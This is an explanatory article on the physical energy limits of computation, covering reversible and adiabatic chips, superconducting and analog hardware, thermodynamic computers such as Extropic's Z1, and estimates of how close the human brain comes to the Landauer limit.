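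Frank and Edwards modelled adiabatic circuits built from the transistors on the industry's roadmap. In their preliminary results, these circuits are up to 405 times as efficient as ordinary ones at the same low voltage, and about 2,400 times as efficient as ordinary ones at the standard voltage at the end of the roadmap. These maximums apply to chips that each run on a hundredth of a watt, so 230,000 of them would draw as much power as one Nvidia Rubin. The larger figure also assumes that thermal noise does no harm when the barrier in a transistor is only about 27 kT.

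The power supply also loses energy. Its voltage has to rise gradually, hold steady, fall gradually and hold again, billions of times, without wasting the charge that comes back. Frank's design at Sandia adds the outputs of several resonators, circuits of coils and capacitors in which energy swings back and forth. In simulations with a simple load, it had a quality factor of about 3,000, meaning it lost about 0.2% of its energy per cycle. A resonator with a quality factor of 20 would lose 27%. Ice River's capacitor array lost 56% of its energy per cycle even though it performed no logic, so much of the room for improvement must be in the supply and its wiring.

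Errors could also build up in a reversible computer, since a mistake on the way forward could leave scratch bits that fail to return to 0. In adiabatic CMOS, each stage connects its wires to the full supply voltage, so small disturbances don't carry over from one stage to the next. A whole bit can still flip, and the machine then has to detect the error and erase the record of it. This takes very little energy if errors are rare. At one error in 10^10 steps, the minimum is a few billionths of kT per step. Recovering the signal energy also reduces the energy lost in keeping signals strong. In Frank and Edwards's model, the most efficient voltage is higher for adiabatic circuits than for ordinary ones, which gives them more protection against noise.

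Chip area is a more serious objection. Vaire admits to "slightly more silicon area" and a lower top speed. The coils are also very large for a chip, about 100 micrometres across in one design in the ACM slides, or some 2,000 times the spacing of transistor gates. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that designers could make up for the slowness by packing cool-running chips closely together, but that this would raise the cost.

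Timing is another difficulty. Ho and colleagues left adiabatic designs out of their CMOS ceiling because engineers would have to redesign their devices substantially to avoid differences in signal delays. The amplifiers that normally carry a clock signal across a chip would also waste the energy that the supply is meant to recover. Vaire replaced them with passive wiring, which can distort the signal over long distances, and had to do part of the design by hand because it lacked suitable software. It plans to keep the reversible parts inside the chip, so customers could run existing software unchanged instead of writing reversible programs.

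### How many people work on it

Cannell set reversible computers aside in the discussion under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* because "nearly nobody is working on them" and engineers had not agreed that they were viable. He wrote in 2023 that the field consisted, to a first approximation, of Frank and some graduate students, and that almost all research on exotic computers was on quantum computing.

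He was exaggerating, but not wildly. Frank's slides from the same year list nine recent staff at Sandia, three of whom had retired or moved on, and collaborators at about half a dozen universities.

By late 2026 the field had a company, Vaire, with a working test chip. Its team includes Frank, as a senior scientist, and Steve Pawlowski, who used to lead a reversible computing group at Intel Labs. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, thinks Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. The effort is still very small. Vaire announced $4.5 million of funding in 2024, less than a tenth of what the US government spent on Yablonovitch's centre for low-energy electronics. According to Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, in April 2026 the company had a small team, seed funding and early silicon meant only as a proof of concept.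 FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, which looks optimistic because its first chip recovered less than half of its energy.

Cannell's description therefore still largely holds, which is a good reason not to expect reversible AI chips within a few years. It is a weaker reason to doubt them in the long run, especially if advanced AI could do the research, as some of his critics suggested.

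### Why cooling does not beat the limit

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer might seem an easy way around it. At −269 °C, or about 4 kelvin, erasing a bit releases as little as 4 × 10^-23 joules, 72 times less than at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to carry that heat out to the warm surroundings. To move an amount of heat Q from a temperature T_cold to a room at T_room, even an ideal refrigerator needs work of at least

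Q × (T_room/T_cold − 1).

The refrigerator's work also ends up as heat in the room, so removing heat Q from the cold computer releases a total of Q × T_room/T_cold. If Q is kT_cold ln 2, the total is kT_room ln 2, the Landauer limit at room temperature. A cold bit also needs a barrier 72 times lower for the same error rate, but even an ideal refrigerator uses up all the energy this saves. Only a computer in naturally cold surroundings, such as deep space, would have a lower limit.

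A cold computer can still use less energy overall, even counting refrigeration, if it loses little enough in each operation. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a current AI chip loses about 10,000 kT for each switch and its wire. A superconducting computer with an ideal refrigerator would use less energy than that chip if it lost fewer than 10,000 kT, measured at its own temperature. Large real refrigerators need perhaps four times the ideal amount of work, which lowers the break-even point to about 2,500 kT. Superconducting circuits have a good chance of losing less than that, because they carry steady currents without resistance and use signals of around a millivolt. Cannell dismissed superconductors as impractical, but DaemonicSigil replied that some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, 77 kelvin, where an ideal refrigerator multiplies the heat by only about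 four.

A recent example is a superconducting memory that stores a bit in a single whirlpool of current. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports that the memory can flip a bit at −269 °C for an estimated five times the minimum energy physics permits, and that its developers claim a million-fold advantage over today's chips before cooling. An ideal refrigerator would reduce that advantage to about 14,000-fold, and one that needs four times as much work would reduce it to about 3,500-fold. Either would still be a large gain, but these estimates are for a single bit, and a whole computer also needs logic and cables to the outside that let heat in.

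Engineers can also combine superconductors with reversible logic. A group at Yokohama National University has built superconducting circuits, including a prototype processor, that switch gradually, much like adiabatic CMOS. If such a machine also avoided erasing bits, it could give off less than kT_cold ln 2 of heat per step. Its total energy use, including refrigeration, could then fall below the room-temperature Landauer limit, if the refrigerator's inefficiency did not cancel the gain.

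## Analog and thermodynamic hardware

All the chips described so far, including reversible ones, represent numbers with bits and keep each bit well above thermal noise. An analog chip represents a number with a continuous current or voltage instead. A thermodynamic computer also uses thermal noise to do part of the calculation. Published estimates of how much energy thermodynamic computers could save range from 14-fold to more than ten-million-fold, and nearly all come from simulations.

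### Multiplying with currents

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying a list of inputs by a grid of weights. An analog crossbar does this with crossed wires and an adjustable resistor at every crossing. The chip applies each input as a voltage to one row. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage times the conductance (the inverse of resistance), so each resistor multiplies one input by one weight. All the currents in a column flow into the same wire, which adds them up. If row i has voltage V_i and its resistor in column j has conductance G_ij, the current at the end of column j is

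I_j = G_1j V_1 + G_2j V_2 + G_3j V_3 + …

A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 resistors performs a million multiplications and about as many additions in one step.

A crossbar stores its weights where it does the arithmetic, much as a synapse stores its own strength. This saves a lot of energy, because fetching a 4-bit weight from a separate memory chip takes about 300 times as much energy as Nvidia's Rubin uses for a 4-bit operation. But a crossbar needs at least one resistor per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would fill a million grids of this size. If the weights don't fit, the chip has to reprogram its resistors, which takes far more energy than using them. A digital chip can also fetch a weight once and use it for many users' requests, so the crossbar's advantage is largest when requests arrive one at a time.

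### The energy cost of precision

Electrons arrive at the end of a column at random intervals. If N of them arrive on average during a measurement, the actual number varies by about √N. A b-bit result has 2^b distinguishable levels. For the noise to be no larger than one level, √N must be at least 2^b, so N must be at least 4^b. Each extra bit therefore takes four times as many electrons and, at a fixed voltage, four times the energy.

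The table applies this rule to a column with 1,000 inputs at 0.5 volts, which performs about 2,000 operations. The table's last column scales Ho and colleagues' CMOS ceiling by the square of the number of bits, as they did.

| Bits in the result | Electrons | Analog minimum per result | Analog minimum per operation | Digital CMOS limit per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 2 × 10^-17 J | 10^-20 J | 2 × 10^-16 J |
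| 8 | 66,000 | 5 × 10^-15 J | 3 × 10^-18 J | 9 × 10^-16 J |
| 12 | 17 million | 1.3 × 10^-12 J | 7 × 10^-16 J | 2 × 10^-15 J |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | 3.4 × 10^-10 J | 1.7 × 10^-13 J | 3 × 10^-15 J |

Going from 4 to 16 bits multiplies the digital energy by 16 and the analog energy by 17 million. Digital hardware uses less energy above about 13 bits. A lower voltage could cut the analog energy roughly tenfold, which would raise the crossover by about two bits. At low precision, charging the wires takes more energy than overcoming noise. Charging a row wire 100 micrometres long to 0.5 volts takes about 5 femtojoules, as much as it takes to overcome noise for an 8-bit result.

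Digital circuits avoid the fourfold rule because each wire carries only two distinct levels. An analog designer can get part of this benefit by splitting an 8-bit weight into two 4-bit weights in neighbouring columns and combining the results digitally. Splitting further, down to one bit per wire, makes the circuit digital.

Digital circuits also do better in long calculations because each gate restores its output to a clean 0 or 1, whereas an analog stage passes its noise on to the next. Neural networks tolerate such noise better than most programs do, so designers of analog chips concentrate on them.

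### Converters

If a crossbar sits inside a digital machine, the chip has to convert every input into a voltage and every output current back into bits. Suppose an 8-bit reading of one output takes one picojoule, about 200 times the minimum set by noise. A column with 1,000 inputs performs 2,000 operations per reading, so the reading adds only 0.5 femtojoules per operation, compared with the 130 femtojoules Rubin uses for an 8-bit operation. A column with ten inputs performs only 20 operations, so the reading adds 50 femtojoules to each and removes much of the advantage.

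Large grids are therefore better, but they lose more information. An exact sum of 1,000 products of 8-bit numbers has up to 26 bits. A digital chip can keep all 26, while an 8-bit converter keeps only the top eight.

A chip can avoid most conversions between analog and digital if the next step is analog too. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University built such a chip from memristors, resistors that retain their setting, and reported it in December 2026. GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026) describes how it handles Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The chip feeds its outputs back into its inputs as voltages until the circuit settles, so no digital processor has to step through the calculation. The physical chip handled 96 variables, a problem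 size that ordinary processors also handle quickly. The fastest reported time, one microsecond, comes from a simulation of a larger circuit.

### Computing with thermal noise

Some AI programs need a lot of randomness. An image generator, for example, may start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. A digital chip spends energy suppressing thermal noise and then more energy calculating random numbers, while a thermodynamic computer uses the thermal noise directly as its source of randomness.

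A thermodynamic computer can use voltages that drift towards lower energy while thermal motion randomly changes them. Once the system reaches equilibrium, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The designer chooses the connections so that the likely states are useful answers. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) presents the first such machine with continuous voltages, an eight-cell circuit that draws random samples and inverts matrices.

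Normal Computing has since designed CN101, a chip for the same two kinds of task, and plans successors for generating images and video. The British research agency ARIA showed the chip in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026). Normal Computing calls CN101 a step towards more AI performance per watt, which is an aim rather than a measured saving.

### A digit classifier in simulation

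In *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, Whitelam (2025) simulated a thermodynamic computer that recognises handwritten digits. It has 74 fluctuating units connected to the image's 784 pixels and is trained in three stages.

1. Whitelam trains an ordinary neural network on the digits and records how active each of its neurons is for each image.
2. For each image, he writes down an ideal path along which every unit moves from zero to a value that matches its neuron.
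3. He adjusts the connections so that the noisy computer becomes as likely as possible to follow that path. In practice, this means minimising the sum of the squares of the random kicks it would need.

The third stage uses gradient descent, the standard training method in machine learning. It needed fewer than a million paths, compared with about 10^13 for an earlier method that imitated natural selection. The trained computer gives its answer after a fifth of its basic response time, before it has settled. In existing circuits, that would take about 0.2 microseconds.

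To process one image, the digital network performs 26,432 multiplications, each followed by an addition. At about one picojoule per pair, a 2014 estimate, this takes 5 × 10^12 kT. In the simulation, the thermodynamic computer released about 10^4 kT of heat. Whitelam allowed up to 10^5 kT for the inputs, plus 10^5 kT for the connections if they aren't built into the hardware. He therefore estimates that a physical version, which nobody has built, would use around 10^5 kT, a saving of more than seven orders of magnitude.

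The estimate excludes the energy needed to read the answer. Charging and discharging a single ordinary wire 10 micrometres long at 0.5 volts takes about 120,000 kT, as much as the estimate for the whole calculation. Delivering 784 pixels over such wires would take about 10^8 kT and reduce the saving to about 50,000-fold.

Digital hardware also has room to improve. At Ho and colleagues' CMOS ceiling, the same network would need 3 × 10^9 kT, nearly 2,000 times less than Whitelam's figure. The thermodynamic computer is also less accurate than the network, classifying 92.0% of test digits correctly compared with 97.3%. A much simpler digital program, which gives each pixel one weight per digit and adds up the results, also reaches about 92%, with 7,840 multiplications.

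Whitelam's related paper, *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025), uses the same approach to produce images of digits from noise, again in a digital simulation.

### Extropic's image generator

The San Francisco company Extropic builds thermodynamic computers from ordinary transistors. Their basic part is the pbit, a circuit whose output flips randomly between two values. An input voltage sets the odds of each value, and connections from neighbouring pbits determine that voltage. As the pbits repeatedly update, the array samples from a probability distribution that the connection strengths define.

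Earlier designs tried to capture all the data in one such distribution. Realistic data form separate clusters, such as images of dogs and images of aeroplanes, with almost nothing in between. The better the model fits the data, the longer it takes to sample, because the array rarely crosses the high energy barrier between clusters. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single distribution with a chain of two to eight simpler ones, each of which removes some noise from the image.

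Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that this design could match GPUs (the graphics chips used for most AI) at generating small black-and-white pictures of clothing, using about 10,000 times less energy. The only hardware they measured was the random-bit circuit, whose output stops depending on its previous value after about 100 nanoseconds. They simulated the array and estimated its energy use with a physical model. The comparison is with general-purpose chips running other kinds of image generator, so it doesn't separate the benefit of thermal noise from the benefit of building a chip for one task. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they combined their design with an ordinary neural network. This let them use a network a tenth of the usual size, but the total energy saving fell to roughly tenfold because that network still used most of the energy.

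Others may cite such estimates as if they were results. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (De, 2026) states that Extropic's hardware achieved the 10,000-fold saving. The paper also claims a theoretical saving of 10^7 for a larger image model, again without hardware. Its calculation starts from 2 × 10^13, divides by an assumed 1,000 for converters to get about 10^10, and then arrives at 10^7 after an overhead of less than 0.1%, without explaining the additional factor of 1,000.

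### The Z1 chip

Extropic has since finished designing a larger chip, Z1, and plans to give customers early access in 2027. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), Z1 has 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 neighbours, and it updates them more than 50 million times a second while using less than one watt.

Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimates the energy needed to run a small language model partly on the company's Z1 chip. Z1 would run the layers that suit it, and an ordinary programmable chip (an FPGA) would run the rest. Together they would use 0.29 microjoules per token (a word or part of a word), 139 times less than an Nvidia H100 running at 10% of its peak and 14 times less than an H100 at full use. These are projections based on tests of similar pbits in an earlier chip.

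The pbits would use only 3% of the energy, at 13 femtojoules per sample, which is still about three million times the thermal energy scale, kT. The one-watt specification would allow up to 74 femtojoules per sample, so it doesn't confirm the 13-femtojoule figure.

Z1 also needs repeated samples to represent a number accurately. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so each extra bit of precision again takes four times as many samples. Extropic assumes 32 samples, which give about 2.5 bits for a pbit with even odds. Its results on how the model improves with size don't account for this loss of precision.

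The estimate also omits the energy of moving data between the two chips. Extropic's transfer times and speed imply that about 115,000 bits would have to move for each token. The next table adds the energy from each of these factors separately. It assumes that the transfer uses 5 picojoules per bit, the figure for reading a separate memory chip. For higher precision, it counts only the extra sampling energy. Extropic gives 40% as a typical level of use for large language models.

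| Estimate for Z1 and FPGA | Energy per token | Saving, H100 at 10% of peak | Saving, H100 at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.29 µJ | 139-fold | 35-fold |
| With data transfer | 0.87 µJ | 47-fold | 12-fold |
| With four more bits of precision | 2.5 µJ | 16-fold | 4-fold |

A larger omission is the final step, which scores every possible next token. Extropic leaves it out for both machines but reports that including it on the FPGA would raise the total energy from 0.29 to 136 microjoules, so this step would use almost all the energy in this small model. In a large model, the final step takes a much smaller share.

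Much of the saving also comes from sparsity. Each output in Z1's layers depends on only four inputs, while the H100 in the comparison multiplies all 512, including the 508 whose weights are zero. For these layers alone, Extropic calculates a 468-fold saving over a fully used H100. Sparsity accounts for a factor of about 128, which leaves a less than fourfold saving per useful operation. GPUs handle irregular sparse networks badly, so the advantage is real for this network. But Extropic found signs that dense networks get more out of each operation, and a fairer test would use the smallest dense network that predicts text equally well.

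### Thermodynamic limits for a neural network

The theoretical limits are far below any of these estimates. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) describes an ideal machine in which a spring ties each neuron to the value set by the previous layer. For any input, exactly one arrangement leaves every spring relaxed. If the input changes slowly enough, the neurons move to the new arrangement without any net work. The Landauer limit doesn't apply because it is the minimum energy needed to reset a memory with several stable states, and this machine has only one stable state for each input.

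At finite speed, friction costs energy. Tkachenko's lower bound for each input is

d × kT × Γ × L²τ₀/τ,

where d is the width of the network, L the number of layers, τ₀ the response time of one layer and τ the time allowed per input. Γ is roughly the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. An extra bit of precision doubles that ratio and quadruples Γ, so at a fixed speed it costs four times the energy here as well.

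Driving the machine faster than it can respond doesn't save energy, because the calculation never finishes. At the fastest useful speed, the minimum energy is about kT for each dimension of the widest layer. Tkachenko puts this at about 10^-14 joules per token for a language model with 65 billion weights. Present hardware uses about one joule per token, and an irreversible 16-bit digital machine at the Landauer limit would use about 10^-8. The physical machine's minimum is lower than the digital one because it depends on the number of values that move, about a million, rather than on the 10^11 operations.

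In simulations of a network with only 20 hidden neurons, the energy came within 4% of the exact form of the bound when the input changed slowly. Accuracy collapsed when the energy fell below the thermal scale. The bound is much more speculative for the language model. The theory doesn't cover attention, the operation such models use to relate words to each other. It also leaves out converters, control circuits, memory and the physical connections that would hold 65 billion weights. Tkachenko acknowledges that these parts use most of the energy today.

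### Depth, speed and errors

The L² in the formula makes deep networks slow. The springs pull in both directions, so a change moves back and forth through the layers, like a random walk, instead of passing straight through. A network of 100 layers needs about 10,000 times the response time of one layer. With the microsecond response of existing thermodynamic circuits, each token would take at least 10 milliseconds. In a digital network, the time grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

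Errors can also limit a network's depth. AlMasri (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat*, analyses "thermodynamic neurons", which represent 0 and 1 by different temperatures. The part that holds the output is finite, so its temperature fluctuates, and this sets a minimum error rate that extra energy cannot reduce. The energy needed grows in proportion to depth for shallow networks, but rises without limit as the depth approaches the whole network's acceptable error rate divided by one layer's minimum error rate. If each layer fails at least once in 10,000 uses and the network may fail once in 100, the network must have fewer than 100 layers.

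This limit applies only to devices that compute with temperatures. Even in those devices, the minimum error falls very quickly as the output reservoir gets larger. But the result suggests that thermodynamic hardware suits wide, shallow networks better than the deep ones used in current AI.

### The energy needed for learning

Learning requires a minimum amount of energy, however slowly it is done. Tkachenko finds that setting each weight takes at least a few kT, because otherwise thermal motion blurs the learned values. For a model with 671 billion weights, this comes to around 10^-8 joules over all of training. Presenting 15 trillion tokens of data at full speed would take about 0.1 joules, still far less than the roughly 10^12 joules that present hardware uses.

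On digital hardware, the minimum energy depends on the amount of data instead. In *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026) calculated the Landauer minimum for fitting a straight line through the origin. The machine takes in n pairs of numbers and keeps only the slope, so it has to erase nearly all the information in the data. The minimum energy is kT ln 2 times the difference between the information in the data and in the slope, and it grows in proportion to n.

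Much of the contrast comes from what each calculation counts. D'Ambrosia and colleagues include clearing the data from memory, while Tkachenko assumes that something outside the machine supplies each example and deals with it afterwards. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* shows how much this choice can change the answer. Copying data into blank memory can give off almost no heat, as in Bennett's construction, and the Landauer limit applies only when the machine clears that memory for reuse. If a physical network learned from a stored dataset, clearing the data would still use energy somewhere in the system, even if the network's own springs and weights used almost none.

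## How close the brain is to the same limits

The brain is a noisy machine that computes with continuous voltages. Yudkowsky wrote that its computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell put it within a factor of about ten of the best that an irreversible machine of its size could do. Their estimates differ mostly because they compared the brain with different limits.

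### Where the brain's energy goes

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) writes that most of the estimates he found put the brain's power use between 10 and 20 watts. According to *The restless brain*, the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy but makes up only 2% of its weight, and a mental task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%. It is therefore hard to separate the energy a particular thought uses from the energy that keeps the brain running.

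Much of the brain's energy goes into pumping ions. A resting neuron holds a voltage of about 70 millivolts across its membrane by pumping sodium ions out and potassium ions in. When the neuron fires, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through, and a pulse called a spike travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre. At each synapse, the spike can release a chemical that opens channels in the next neuron and lets more ions flow. The pumps then have to move these ions back. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) reports that maintaining the membrane voltages takes at least half of the brain's energy.

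One turn of the pump moves three sodium ions and two potassium ions and uses one molecule of ATP, which releases about 25 kT. Moving those five ions takes about 16 kT at typical ion concentrations, so the pump wastes only about 9 kT. A spike uses a lot of energy because so many ions have to be pumped. According to Carlsmith, a typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT. That is the energy released by 400 million to 4 billion ATP molecules.

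The brain spends some of its energy on work other than signalling, such as maintaining its cells. Carlsmith cites loose estimates that this work takes 40% of the energy in the whole brain and 25% in the grey matter of the cortex. *The restless brain* gives a similar split, with 60–80% for signalling.

Dividing the signalling energy between communication and computation is harder, because a synapse both receives a message and weights it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that spikes travelling along axons use 17% of the energy in grey matter. Levy and Calvert (2020) define computation narrowly in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* and find that it needs very little power. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* puts the cortex's total energy use at about 249 kilocalories a day, or 12 watts. By these figures, computation uses less than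 2% of the cortex's energy, and communication and upkeep use the rest.

### How many operations it performs

Carlsmith's preferred method starts from synaptic operations, each of which is one synapse's response to one incoming spike. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he estimates that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model each one, so a computer would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Modelling what determines whether each of 10^11 neurons fires gives the same range, at 100 to a million FLOP per second per neuron.

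He compared this with estimates from other methods.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Modelling synapses and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's signals, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Image-recognition networks, compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
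| Communication capacity, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He gave a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He has a background in philosophy rather than neuroscience, and he stressed that experts do not agree.

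These figures describe what a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks, not what the brain does. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes but is only one FLOP. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that rating a nervous system in FLOP per second may be a "mismeasurement".

A critic of Cannell made the same point in an online discussion, *So true 8-bit equivalent analog multiplication requires about 100k carriers/switches*. The critic argued that simulating the particles in a container of gas might take 10^15 FLOP per second, but the particles are not doing any arithmetic. Cannell answered that a graphics chip's peak speed also doesn't measure how well a program uses it. He treats the usefulness of each synaptic operation as a question about the brain's software. That is a fair way to compare hardware,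 but even if no machine could perform a synaptic operation with much less energy, a machine that needed fewer operations could still use less energy to think.

### Testing the half-million figure

A short calculation gives nearly the same number as Yudkowsky's.

1. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. Twenty watts would therefore pay for 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second.
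2. Suppose the brain performs 10^15 synaptic operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range.
3. Suppose each operation is equivalent to multiplying two 8-bit numbers and erasing both, which makes 16 erasures. The brain then erases 1.6 × 10^16 bits per second.
4. Dividing the first rate by the second puts the brain 420,000 times above the Landauer limit.

This is a reconstruction, and Yudkowsky may have reasoned differently. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

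| Changed assumption | Energy used, as a multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|
| None | 420,000 |
| 10 watts instead of 20 | 210,000 |
| Signalling energy only (12 watts) | 250,000 |
| 10^13 operations per second | 42 million |
| 10^17 operations per second | 4,200 |
| 1 bit erased per operation | 6.7 million |
| 512 bits erased per operation | 13,000 |

Uncertainty about the brain's power hardly affects the result, because it is no more than a factor of two. Counting only Levy and Calvert's 0.2 watts for computation would lower the multiple to about 4,000, but a brain could not compute without also communicating. The result depends far more on the number of operations and how many bits each one erases. The figure of 512 bits is an estimate, cited by Carlsmith, for an efficient 8-bit multiplier of the present kind, including its intermediate results. The most favourable combination of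 assumptions puts the brain only 66 times above the limit, and the least favourable puts it 670 million times above. Half a million is a reasonable value within that range, but the evidence is also consistent with other values.

Counting bits of information instead of operations avoids some of these choices. In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues measured how much energy blowflies use to process what they see. *Brain activity and cognition* gives their result as 10^4 ATP molecules per bit. At 25 kT per molecule, this is about 360,000 times the Landauer limit, close to Yudkowsky's figure of half a million. The article also gives the result as 5 × 10^-14 joules, but that is the energy of about 500,000 ATP molecules, so the two numbers cannot describe the same process. Carlsmith reports the study's full range as 10^5 to 10^8 kT per bit, depending on the synapse or cell, which puts Yudkowsky's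 figure near the low end. The comparison is loose, since passing on a bit in a fly's eye differs from computing in a human cortex.

David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, also expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limit of efficiency. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon, though he does not know the actual figure for neurons. Living cells can evidently process information efficiently when only a few molecules are involved, since a ribosome, which builds proteins, comes within about two orders of magnitude of the limit.

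Wolpert's description somewhat understates the axon's efficiency, because a spike reaches many synapses. The counts above imply 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Carlsmith's study, estimates that a spike carries roughly ten bits. On these figures, delivering one bit to one synapse takes between 10^5 and 10^7 kT, a range that again includes Yudkowsky's figure.

Wolpert also warns that Landauer's formula describes a simpler system than the brain. It applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, in surroundings at a single temperature. The brain constantly takes in new information, its bits depend on one another, and its parts exchange heat with surroundings at several temperatures. He accepts the simple calculation as a first estimate of the maximum number of bits the brain could erase, but thinks a rigorous version would take a large research project.

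### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell compares the brain with an irreversible machine of the same size that performs the same synaptic operations. He estimates the least energy such a machine would need for its synapses and for its wiring.

He treats a synapse as an analog multiplier. The incoming spike is one number, the strength of the synapse is the other, and the electric charge that flows into the next neuron is the product. Ions carry this charge, and eight bits of precision take about 66,000 of them by the fourfold rule for analog chips, or about 100,000 by Cannell's formula. At 0.06 to 0.1 electronvolts per ion, one multiplication takes 6,000 to 10,000 electronvolts. At 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, all the synapses together would need at least 0.1 to 1.6 watts.

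Cannell assumes the brain's wiring consists of about a billion metres of axons and dendrites (the branches that receive signals), each carrying 10 bits per second. His tile model gives a minimum of about 1 watt for this wiring. The total is 1 to 3 watts, compared with the 10 watts he assumes for the whole brain. He concludes that the brain is "at or within an OOM [order of magnitude] or so" of the limit for its size.

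Some biological evidence fits this picture. About 10^5 ions cross the receiving membrane when a typical synapse responds, close to the number Cannell calculated for 8 bits. If axons took 17% of the energy throughout a 20-watt brain, they would use 3.4 watts, only a few times his minimum. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* explains that axons are already nearly as thin as they can be, because ion channels open at random and would set off false spikes in a much thinner axon. Jamadar (2025) describes the brain as organised to compute as much as possible while using as little energy as possible. This evidence shows that the brain makes good use of membranes and ions, but not that other materials would need as much energy.

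Cannell has a stronger argument that does not depend on counting ions. A synapse also stores its own strength, reads it, and adjusts it as the brain learns. He says a digital circuit doing all this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. He allows about 1 eV for each transistor, or 10 eV including its wiring. At 10^15 operations per second, such a machine would use 16 to 160 watts, so the brain would already match or beat the best irreversible digital hardware. This comparison probably favors the brain too much. If only a tenth of the transistors switched in each cycle, as in a working chip, the machine would use 1.6 to 16 watts.

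He also calculated that a millionfold improvement in efficiency would cut the brain's power from 10 watts to 10^-5 watts, leaving about 0.06 eV for each of its 10^15 operations per second. He estimated that wiring takes about 90% of the energy, so even wires that used no energy would give only a tenfold gain. He is right that only a reversible machine could achieve the rest of the improvement if it had to perform the same operations at the same rate.

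### How much precision a synapse needs

The analog estimate depends heavily on assuming 8 bits of precision. Cannell cites measurements in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, that put the average precision of a synapse at about 5 bits. Five bits require 1/64 as many carriers as eight, which would reduce the minimum power for the synapses from around a watt to a few hundredths of a watt. Cannell replies that precise synapses use so much more energy than imprecise ones that they largely determine the average energy use.

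That reply helps only if many synapses work at 8 bits. The hippocampus measurements compared the sizes of synapses, so they indicate how precisely a synapse can store its strength, but not how precisely it responds to each spike. Synapses in the cortex often release no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, which makes 8 bits per spike hard to believe.

If the true precision is 5 bits or fewer, Cannell's conclusion depends almost entirely on the wiring, and his minimum energy for the wiring comes from the tile model. The brain may use less than that minimum. *Brain Efficiency* cites an estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that a spike in a nerve fibre uses about twice the Landauer limit per nanometre, or roughly 5 femtojoules per millimetre, which is half the lowest figure the tile model allows.

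### Whether the multiplication has to be analog

In a reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil accepts that an 8-bit analog multiplication might take about 6,000 eV but denies that a machine has to multiply that way. A digital multiplication takes in two 8-bit numbers, and erasing all 16 bits at the Landauer limit takes about 0.3 eV, some 20,000 times less. Even if the brain made use of the noise in a synapse, that would not justify the analog estimate, because a machine can take randomness from its surroundings and recover a little energy in the process.

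Cannell called this "nonsense" because DaemonicSigil had not analysed any workable multiplier or the wiring it would need. He is right that no conventional circuit could come close to 0.3 eV, though the laws of physics would allow a reversible circuit to reach it.

Comparing the brain with each limit shows why the two positions are compatible. At 20 watts and 10^15 operations per second, the brain uses about 125,000 eV per synaptic operation. In the table, each operation counts as one 8-bit multiplication.

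| Kind of machine | Minimum per multiplication | Brain's energy use as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible inside, erasing only the two inputs | 0.3 eV | 420,000 |
| Erasing all 512 bits at the Landauer limit | 9.5 eV | 13,000 |
| Losing 1 eV for each of the 512 bits | 512 eV | 240 |
| The same, with ten times the energy to include wiring | 5,100 eV | 24 |
| Analog, with 100,000 charge carriers | 6,000 eV | 21 |

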